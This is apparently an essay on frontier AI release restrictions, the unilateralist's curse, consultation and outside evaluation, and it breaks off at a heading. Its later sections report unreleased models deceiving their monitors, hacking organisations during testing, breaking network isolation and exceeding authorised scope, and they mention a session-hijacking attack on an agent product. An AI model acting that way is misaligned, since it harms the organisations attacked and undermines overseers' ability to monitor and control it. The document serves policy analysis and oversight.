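OpenAI restricted particular functions of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company had introduced new safety practices after finding that Astra, its next model, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. In September, OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* described Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" cyber level. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber capabilities.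 Ordinary customers therefore get most of the model's benefits, but the restriction works only if users can't get around the refusals. The US government said it had acted against Fable 5 because someone had published a way around that model's safeguards.

OpenAI halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could not have solved this problem by choosing customers carefully, because the model might have acted on its own and even an honest customer could have lost control of it.

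Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access, as 9to5Google reported. Companies also limit early access when computing capacity is short or a product is unfinished, so the restriction doesn't prove that Google was worried about safety. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, so any caution over Argon did little to slow the series.

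### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced further restrictions at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Press accounts differed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reported only a delay in training. A CNN report carried by Scripps News added that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that the company had postponed "some" launches.

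The accounts differ partly because Amodei described several measures. Three of them restrict what Anthropic does with its models:

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining, the first stage of training, of the next model, planned for November | Smaller-scale research and development inside the company | January at the earliest, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety |
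| Release hold | General release of new frontier models, or of some of them | Availability of models already released, including two from 9 November | When Anthropic's safeguards against misuse are strong enough |
| Waiting period | Use of each newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Work on safety, security and alignment (making models behave as people intend) | 14 days after training |

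Anthropic had therefore not paused AI development as a whole, a step Amodei called "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay. He said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay was mainly meant to gain time to secure the company's model weights and improve alignment. In a footnote reported by TechCrunch and reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Amodei conceded that the research still under way would let the company make up some of the lost time.

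Delaying training goes further than withholding a trained model, because a model that doesn't exist can't be stolen or break out of a test. But it's hard to say how much harm a delay prevents, since nobody knows yet what the model could do.

### How many months withholding buys

Withholding a capability protects the public only until someone else releases an equivalent. Open-weight equivalents matter most because nobody controls who uses them. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that comparison is sound and refers to the models that Anthropic held back, open-weight models lagged by about eight months counting from February, when Anthropic had the capability, or six counting from April, when it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld its models for the first four of those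 eight months, until June.

Amodei's general estimate is similar. He wrote in November that American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, though not all Chinese models have open weights. Freedom Bunker reported a much shorter gap. It said that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, two months after Astra's release. But that index does not measure cyber attacks alone, and a model can nearly match another's general score while being far behind it at a particular dangerous task.

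A developer with a leading model might therefore plan on a lead of about six months, and should not count on a full year. This estimate is rough because it relies heavily on one company's statements about its own lead. It also concerns cyber attacks, and the lead could be quite different for biological or chemical capabilities.

Another company may also release something similar first. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot but decided not to release it. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he said he suspected he had been right to wait, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

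The value of a six-month delay depends on how people use it. Once a software company repairs a flaw and its customers install the repair, attackers can't use that flaw again, however good their models become. A temporary restriction can therefore prevent some harm permanently. Amodei argued in October that the four-month hold had given many companies time to prepare, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). That is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible for software. A toxic molecule has no comparable repair. Holding back a system like MegaSyn mostly postpones the danger, unless others use the time to improve controls on ingredients or prepare medical treatment.

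A restriction should also have a review date. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, withholding the original mainly hurts defenders who would have used it. The nine-person firm could commit to reviewing its decision every two months, and sooner if a comparable open-weight model appeared.

### Objections to withholding

Some critics think that companies restrict their models for publicity. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is, and people were already suspicious when OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text-writing model, in 2019. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* applied the complaint to Anthropic's training delay, pointing out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the October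 prospectus for its stock market listing. Eleven days after the listing, it presented the delay to the public as leadership on safety, while continuing to release products.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. The same critic warned against reading too much into the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. He also believed Anthropic really had moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay in releasing Mythos is harder to dismiss as publicity. Amodei said the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead because of it. He said this in October, long after the delay had ended.

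A company can have selfish motives and still prevent harm. Reason's article accepted that Anthropic would benefit from looking responsible and from slowing down imitators, and still welcomed the decision on Mythos Preview. But the publicity motive gives outsiders a reason to doubt claims they can't check. A developer that withholds a system therefore owes it to the public to explain, as far as it safely can, what the system does, what exactly it is holding back, and what would have to change before release.

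Another objection to restricted access is that it gives the developer the power to decide who can defend themselves. An article in Reason called Project Glasswing a cartel and warned that large companies could use the language of safety to exclude smaller competitors. The article still preferred the arrangement, for a time, to waiting for lawmakers and regulators, because companies could change it more easily.

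How much this matters depends on the software. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a widely used operating system, millions of people who never had access to the model benefit. But if no chosen partner maintains an unusual system, its owner gets no such help. A small manufacturer of infusion pumps could be in that position, which would put patients who use its pumps at risk. To answer the objection, a developer could publish its criteria for choosing users, let others apply, and reserve places for organisations that protect people who could never pay. It should be especially wary of limiting access to its investors or largest customers.

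Withholding a model from outsiders concentrates power even more, because the developer's staff can still use it. It may also be unsafe. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models they were struggling to control. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, some of these models concealed their reasoning or gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. It also said that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *Stop training new models* described a further option of offering the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

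IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes a reply from Anthropic's spokesperson that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The article's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious the reported problems are. But the companies' own disclosures support the spokesperson's point. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. All of these break-ins happened during the companies' own testing, not at a customer's request. In Anthropic's case, the testers had deliberately switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*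 (2026).

Both companies also stopped some internal work in response. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). OpenAI now requires developers to isolate the training environments of its frontier models from the internet.

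Restricting access thus protects against misuse by outsiders, but does much less about a model that acts on its own. If the flaw-finding model only did what its users asked, the nine-person firm could reasonably keep it on a secure server and let pump manufacturers use it. If the model had started attacking systems that nobody had told it to test, the firm would also have a duty to the public to disconnect it from the internet before running it again, and to shut it down if the firm couldn't contain it.

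## Consulting other developers, experts and affected people before release

A developer that decides alone whether to release a system can easily get it wrong. Its staff designed the tests, have spent months on the system, and may not know how a hospital or a criminal would use it. If only one developer could release such a system, honest mistakes would hold back useful systems about as often as they let out dangerous ones. When several developers have similar systems, honest mistakes mostly lead to dangerous releases, because only one developer has to underestimate the danger and the others can't reverse its release.

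### The most optimistic actor decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the team think publishing is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. That scientist may be well-meaning and careful. In the paper's model, everyone cares only about the common good, and each person is as likely to underestimate the value of publishing as to overestimate it.

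Suppose that N actors could each release a system whose true value to the world is V. If V is negative, nobody should release it, but nobody knows V. Each actor sees V plus an independent error from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with spread σ, and releases the system if the resulting estimate is positive. The chance that someone releases it is then:

P(release) = 1 − (1 − Φ(V/σ))^N

Φ(V/σ) is the chance that a single actor's estimate comes out positive. One minus that figure is the chance that the actor holds back, and raising the result to the power N gives the chance that all N actors do. If the system is moderately harmful, with V = −σ, a single actor would release it about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor releases it rises to about 58% with five actors and about 82% with ten, even though each actor's own chance of releasing it stays the same.

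The same five actors would do much better if they decided together. Under a majority vote, they would release the harmful system about 3% of the time. If they acted on the average of their estimates, they would release it about 1% of the time, because independent errors tend to cancel out.

For the nine-person firm, N is the number of groups that have a comparable flaw-finding model and could publish it. The founders may not know N, so they have a reason to ask around before they decide.

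Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. AI developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so they may share blind spots. The chance that five actors release a system with V = −σ depends on how closely their errors are correlated:

| How the five decide | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can release | 58% | 41% | 16% |
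| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Average of their estimates | 1% | 10% | 16% |

When the actors' errors are correlated, the curse is milder, but consultation is also less useful. If all five actors have made the same mistake, asking the other four is no better than asking nobody. A developer should therefore look for advisers who would make different mistakes from its own. The founders might learn more from a hospital engineer than from another AI company that ran the same tests.

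The model also assumes that everyone is trying to estimate the same thing. Suppose instead that five companies would each profit from a release, and this prospect adds σ to each company's estimate. When V = −σ, each company's estimate averages zero, so each releases the system half the time. The chance that at least one company releases it rises to 97%, and a majority vote among them would still approve the release 50% of the time. Sharing evidence can correct factual mistakes, but it does little to stop companies from putting their own revenue ahead of other people's safety.

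### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. The most obvious way to do this is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may fail if they can't identify each other or still disagree after a full discussion.

An actor who can't talk to the others can set a higher threshold for release. It should ask what the system would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, because that is when its decision determines whether the system is released. If true values centre on zero and vary as much as the errors in the estimates, each of two actors should release only when its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

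A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the unilateralist's curse applies only to people who naively act on their own impressions. A thoughtful researcher would realise that her choice matters only if everyone else stays silent, and that their silence suggests they saw a problem. But if everyone reasoned this way and stayed silent regardless of their impressions, she could learn nothing from their silence. The post therefore proposes that each person with a favourable impression publish only some of the time. If there are 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and a paper is equally likely to be good or harmful, each person with a favourable impression should publish about 15% of the time. The group would still publish about 43% of harmful papers, compared with 99% if everyone acted naively and about 2% if they took a majority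 vote. Even highly rational developers would therefore gain a lot from talking to each other.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggested that people could keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among everyone able to act, or, if they can't vote, imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

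The paper left open who should have a vote. If only those able to release a system can vote, this excludes people who thought it too dangerous to build and the millions whom its release might affect. But an actor that intends to release the system whatever the result has a weak claim to take part.

One worry is that conformity would have silenced people who turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They admit that history does not clearly support their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that other pressures to conform may once have been so strong that the curse was a useful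 counterweight. Neither side has systematically counted cases, so history doesn't settle the question. But the mistakes that matter most here are irreversible, while a maverick who consults others and then waits can usually still act later.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that institutions often limit the problem. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. He thought the curse mattered most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups.

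### How GPT-2's replicators decided

OpenAI gave the idea an early test on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 117 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions, up to 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane reconstructed what happened next from blog posts, Twitter messages and 42 interviews with members of the research community between 2019 and 2021.

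A senior OpenAI employee said that staff had spent months trying the model out, and that people had asked the company not to release it before the American elections of November 2018. In January 2019 a Google team listed writing long, realistic articles among the possible uses of a similar method. OpenAI's staff decided to speak publicly first, partly to shape the debate. They also wanted the field to practise caution on a modest danger before a serious one arrived.

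OpenAI gave other researchers little part in this decision. Some complained that journalists got to try GPT-2 before scientists did. By August OpenAI had named four outside research groups that were studying the larger versions, under licences that forbade them to share the model. The groups worked on disinformation, use by extremists, bias and the detection of machine-written text. A member of OpenAI's policy team defended involving people from outside computer science. He said AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use such a model to topple a government in East Africa, whereas experts on disinformation did.

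The plan also depended on people OpenAI did not control. Shevlane estimated that training a copy of the largest model would cost $25,000 to $50,000 in computing, so many groups could have made one.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, tried to replicate the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Google gave him free computing worth about $43,000 by his estimate, and he spent around 200 hours on it. In June 2019 he announced that he had succeeded and would publish the model unless someone changed his mind. He also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and some of GPT-2's authors. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, using Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy took the danger more seriously after the call but still leaned towards publishing.

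He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher conceded that releasing this model would probably do little harm. But he argued that developers of far more dangerous systems would one day need time to make them safe, and would be more likely to take it if nobody mocked or undercut a laboratory for being careful. Leahy immediately changed his mind and did not release the model. He told Shevlane that he had not wanted to become famous as the first person to break the new norm.

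Leahy gave up less by not releasing his model than it might seem. His *Addendum* reported that it performed significantly worse than OpenAI's, and he had also published his code and instructions for building the dataset in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He was a great admirer of MIRI, so the same argument from a stranger might have had less effect. Even so, two conversations persuaded him to withhold a model that OpenAI had no power to stop him from releasing.

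Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their replication of the largest GPT-2 model in August 2019. They had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice and received no reply, and they did not discuss publication with OpenAI's policy team. They argued in their post, *OpenGPT-2*, that if they could copy GPT-2 with no experience of language modelling, many other people could too, and that such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. The project used about $500,000 of free computing from Google, though Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000.

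Their argument has some force, but a model that many people could copy is still harder to misuse than one that anyone can download. The students also could not undo their decision. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the dataset the students had built for the project nearly 500,000 times a month.

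Other groups consulted to varying degrees. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover to write fake news so that researchers could study how to detect it. The lead author had heard from other language researchers who thought such models were dangerous. At first, the team gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email, and he checked them by searching for their names online. In September, Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2 after talking to the Partnership on AI but not to OpenAI's policy team. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 waited for OpenAI to release first, though AI21 disagreed about the danger.

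OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November. Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success because it delayed malicious actors from downloading an equivalent model by about four to seven months. OpenAI's own review found that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not appeared. The episode is therefore better evidence of how researchers respond to requests for restraint than of whether restraint prevents harm. It also suggests that a laboratory that wants other researchers to show restraint should name a contact and make sure that person replies.

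### Consultation that led to a repair

A later case went further because the people consulted could fix the problem. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for the sequences of known toxins and dangerous viruses. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that freely available AI protein design tools could rewrite a toxin's sequence so that the software often missed it, even though the predicted structure remained similar. They tested this only on computers and did not make the proteins. Wittmann and colleagues published the work in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

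Before publishing, the researchers told the US government, biosecurity specialists, DNA synthesis companies and the makers of the screening software what they had found. They then worked confidentially with the software makers for about ten months to improve the programs. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work as toxins.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, controls access to the sensitive data and code, which were left out of the publication and are held in tiers by level of hazard. Applicants must explain who they are and why they want the material, and approved applicants must accept conditions on its use. Other scientists can therefore check the findings without the researchers publishing instructions for evading the software, and Microsoft does not decide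 alone who gets access.

Some redesigned toxins still got through after the repair, and screening can't stop an order to a company that doesn't screen. But the design tools were already public and the Microsoft researchers could not have withdrawn them, so warning the people who ran the defences was probably the most useful thing they could do. The founders with the flaw-finding model could likewise warn the makers of infusion pumps first, and agree with them on a date for warning the public.

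### Whether people at risk must consent

The danger from the pumps falls on the patients rather than on the manufacturers who can repair them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compared developers to a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but Häggström pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whom, in Häggström's view, the coming release of GPT-5 would put at risk.

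Häggström concluded that AI companies need collective consent through democratic elections, with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understand it. He thought that none of this existed in 2025. He did not think that the informed consent doctors need from each patient carried over to technology that affects everyone. If each person could refuse, a single objector could stop any large project, and most of the technical progress that made societies rich would have been impossible. It would be misleading to call the arrangement informed consent if people could not refuse.

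He also warned against judging each release separately. People who accepted a 2% risk of human extinction from one model would not have agreed to the same risk from every later one. After 35 such releases, the total risk would exceed 50%. Anyone who rejects the essay's assumption that extinction is a real possibility will find its demands excessive. But the point about repeated risks also applies to lesser dangers, such as a series of models that each make hospital equipment slightly easier to attack.

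Voters can decide through elections what kinds of risk companies may impose, but elections are too slow and too general for deciding whether nine people should license one model. The founders also cannot ask every patient who might one day need an infusion pump, but they can ask people who can speak for those patients, such as patient groups, hospital safety officers and a health regulator. The founders should not describe this consultation as consent. It would still give the people at risk a chance to object and to point out dangers the firm had missed.

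Commercial developers seldom go even that far. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared official advice with practice by analysing 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies, then surveying 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewing ten of them. The guidance mostly recommended participation as a way to give affected people more power, understand how a system would be used, and anticipate its risks.

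The survey asked most questions about one particular system that the respondent had worked on:

| Group | Said the system affected this group | Involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |

Respondents were not significantly more likely to involve either group when they expected the system to affect it. They consulted typical users far more often (58%), usually by having them try a prototype or test the system's usability. By then the company had generally decided what the system was for. Eight of the ten interviewees said consultation results could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and said managers responded only to the danger of bad publicity.

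Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through a paid survey site and the rest through their own online networks, so the percentages may not hold for the industry as a whole. The interviewees had volunteered and were probably more interested in participation than most. The survey also covered AI systems of all kinds, and companies may take more care over a system that could help someone make a weapon. But the pattern is to be expected when the company chooses whom to consult, since users, unlike bystanders, can stop paying. In the survey, development teams, senior executives and lawyers were most likely to decide whom to involve. A developer that wants to hear from bystanders will probably have to assign someone to start consulting them before managers promise a launch date.

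### Leaks, delay and vetoes

Consulting people about a dangerous capability can spread it. Bostrom and colleagues noted that disclosure may itself be the step in dispute. Consultation can also increase the number of people able to act alone. If the founders sent their model's weights to four other laboratories for comment, five groups would hold the model instead of one, and the chance of a harmful release in the earlier example would rise from 16% to 58%.

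The founders should therefore share only what each adviser needs. A patient group needs to know what kinds of equipment are at risk and how badly an attack could hurt someone, but not how the attack works. A manufacturer needs details only about its own pump. A technical expert who has to examine the model can use it on the firm's server. If even the existence of the capability is sensitive, the founders can begin by consulting one or two people who already handle such secrets.

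How long consultation should take depends on its purpose. A few conversations were enough to change Leahy's mind, while the repairs to DNA screening took ten months. The founders could probably collect objections to a restricted trial from a few pump manufacturers in a week or two, and they could end the trial if it went badly. They should allow much longer before an open release, because no later check could catch a mistake. In either case, they should announce an end date, after which they will decide with whatever advice they have. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer needs to know at once, and wider consultation can wait.

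Letting any one adviser block a release would create the opposite problem. If a system is moderately beneficial, with V = +σ, and any of five advisers could veto it, at least one would mistakenly do so about 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treated this as the same curse in reverse and gave the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. A competitor with a veto would also have a commercial reason to use it.

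A developer that has a duty to consult others should not normally have to follow their advice. But it must ask while it can still change its plans, give advisers enough information to form a view, and answer serious objections with reasons. If several independent advisers object for the same reason, the developer should need strong evidence to go ahead. A rival's objection deserves attention if the rival points to a danger that others can confirm, but much less if the rival is in effect just asking the developer to wait.

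### Competition law

Competition law limits what rivals can agree to after consulting each other. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, with some exceptions. If two AI companies agreed to hold back their best models until the spring, they would be limiting what they sell, and they could face an investigation even if they feared a disaster.

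A safety motive is not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument because antitrust law does not allow competitors to justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

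Companies have more freedom to exchange technical warnings. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, noting that such information is usually very technical and quite different from prices or business plans. A warning that a certain kind of model can take over infusion pumps resembles this technical information, unlike a discussion of launch dates, prices or customers.

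Hugging Face's example from 2019 suggests a legally safer way for companies to support each other's caution. It announced that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. One of its employees said this was a matter of fairness, since the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. Under American law, a company does not make an unlawful agreement merely by deciding for itself to follow a rival's public example. If the two companies also exchanged private assurances, it would be much harder to show that each had decided independently.

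The founders who promised to consult another laboratory before a sale should take legal advice if that laboratory competes with them. They should not discuss the price or their other commercial plans with it, and they should keep a record showing that they made the final decision themselves. Promising to let a competitor block the sale would be harder to defend than promising to listen to it, which leaves the founders free to sell. If the laboratory can't judge the danger without commercial details, the founders could give those details to an independent expert, who would pass on only the conclusions about safety.

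## Giving outside evaluators and governments a say before release

Most advisers have to rely on what a developer tells them about its system. An outside evaluator can run its own tests or inspect the company's records, so its opinion is worth more. But the developer usually decides what the evaluator may see and when, and can hold a consultation that has no chance of changing the release decision.

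### The unpublished agreement of 2023

At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. Press coverage listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies. Nobody published the text of an agreement, and in its press release the government said only that both sides recognised their crucial role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment.

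In 2024 critics accused several of the companies of breaking their agreement by releasing models that Britain's AI Safety Institute had not tested first. When journalists asked, the companies did not deny having promised something, which suggests at least a verbal understanding. But outsiders can't tell whether it covered every new model, how early the institute should have had access, or whether the companies had agreed to anything that specific. The critics could reasonably say the companies had violated the spirit of the agreement, but they could not point to a term anyone had broken. A company that did share its models could not prove it had kept its promise either.

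Later arrangements were more definite. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that it worked with the American and British institutes, among others, and that outside assessors had received early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model.

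Both institutes have since changed their names, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes its agreements with them as voluntary. Under these agreements, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. But by combining them with a trick that hijacks the agent, it could take over the user's session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. The testing was clearly worthwhile, but customers could apparently already use the product when CAISI found the problem. And because the agreements are voluntary, neither government can use them to make a company share a model for testing.

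### What an evaluation agreement has to settle

An agreement's scope determines which questions the evaluator can answer. Suppose the nine-person firm asks an evaluator whether its flaw-finding model refuses requests from criminals, and the evaluator truthfully says yes. If the firm then licenses the weights to a customer who can remove the refusals, the evaluation won't have covered the danger the license creates. The scope should match the form of release the developer plans, and the evaluator should be free to investigate anything alarming it finds.

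How far evaluators can trust their results depends on their access to the model. An evaluator that can only send questions to a model may miss abilities that someone with the weights could bring out by fine-tuning it (training it further). METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's conclusion that it could not reliably judge the launched model's risky capabilities without testing the final version and fine-tuning it itself. A company could have described this work as independent testing before release, and readers might have assumed that the evaluators had cleared the model.

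Evaluators also need enough time. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and return visits brought the total to six. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One investigator said the agents' output was often wrong or missed key details.

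The company also needs time before launch to act on the results. If tests take three weeks, fixes take four and a second round of tests takes one, an evaluator has to start at least eight weeks before the release date. If it starts only two weeks before, the company probably won't fix any danger it reports before release.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires, among other things, that an evaluator hold no equity in the company. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access. If a harsh report would keep it from being invited back, it has a reason to soften its findings. A company that chooses its own evaluators can also avoid the harshest ones from the start. A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing to several assessments in advance, or by letting someone else choose the evaluator.

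Without a right to publish, an evaluator can't correct a company that quotes only the flattering parts of the evaluator's report. The company has a legitimate interest in hiding some details, such as instructions for an attack, but if it can remove any information it calls confidential, it can remove the evidence for a conclusion and then call the conclusion unsupported. METR (2026) showed one way to guard against this when it reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it also wrote an updated review. METR published both versions, explained the differences, and recommended that readers use the original. Readers could see how METR had judged the report before Anthropic changed it.

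Finally, the agreement should state what happens if the results are bad. In October 2023, OpenAI described an unusually strong arrangement in which a board it shared with Microsoft had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold. The board reviewed GPT-4. Microsoft could object through the board, but it had a financial reason not to, because it had invested in OpenAI and sold products based on its models. Most outside evaluators have less reason to approve a release but no power to stop it.

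An agreement can require a company to act on an evaluator's findings without giving the evaluator a full veto. The company could promise to delay the release if a specified test gives a specified result, or to answer the evaluator's objections in writing before launch. The founders of the nine-person firm could agree that if the evaluator finds that a novice could use their model to attack infusion pumps, they will not license it until the manufacturers have had time to repair the pumps. They should agree on this before testing starts, when nobody knows whether it will lose them the sale.

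### The pledges of September 2026 and Anthropic's terms

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic's offices with access close to an employee's. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reported that the evaluators would have desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings on risks, incidents and practices, and on what access they had or had not received, without Anthropic's editorial control. Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

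The companies found it harder to agree on contracts. In October, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared reports would leak trade secrets. Reuters later reported, in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that Anthropic had become more open in the talks.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic's staff may share nearly all other information with them, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly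 defined categories, but METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms come close to what Amodei promised, though the exclusion of model architecture could matter if a design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A more basic worry is that six people can't keep up with a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of procedure. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, and advised readers to treat the findings as those of a pilot. But even a small team can discourage a company from hiding problems if it can't predict which records the team will read.

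Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. For now, if SecureBio publishes nothing, outsiders won't know whether it found nothing worrying or Anthropic refused permission.

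### OpenAI's four agreements

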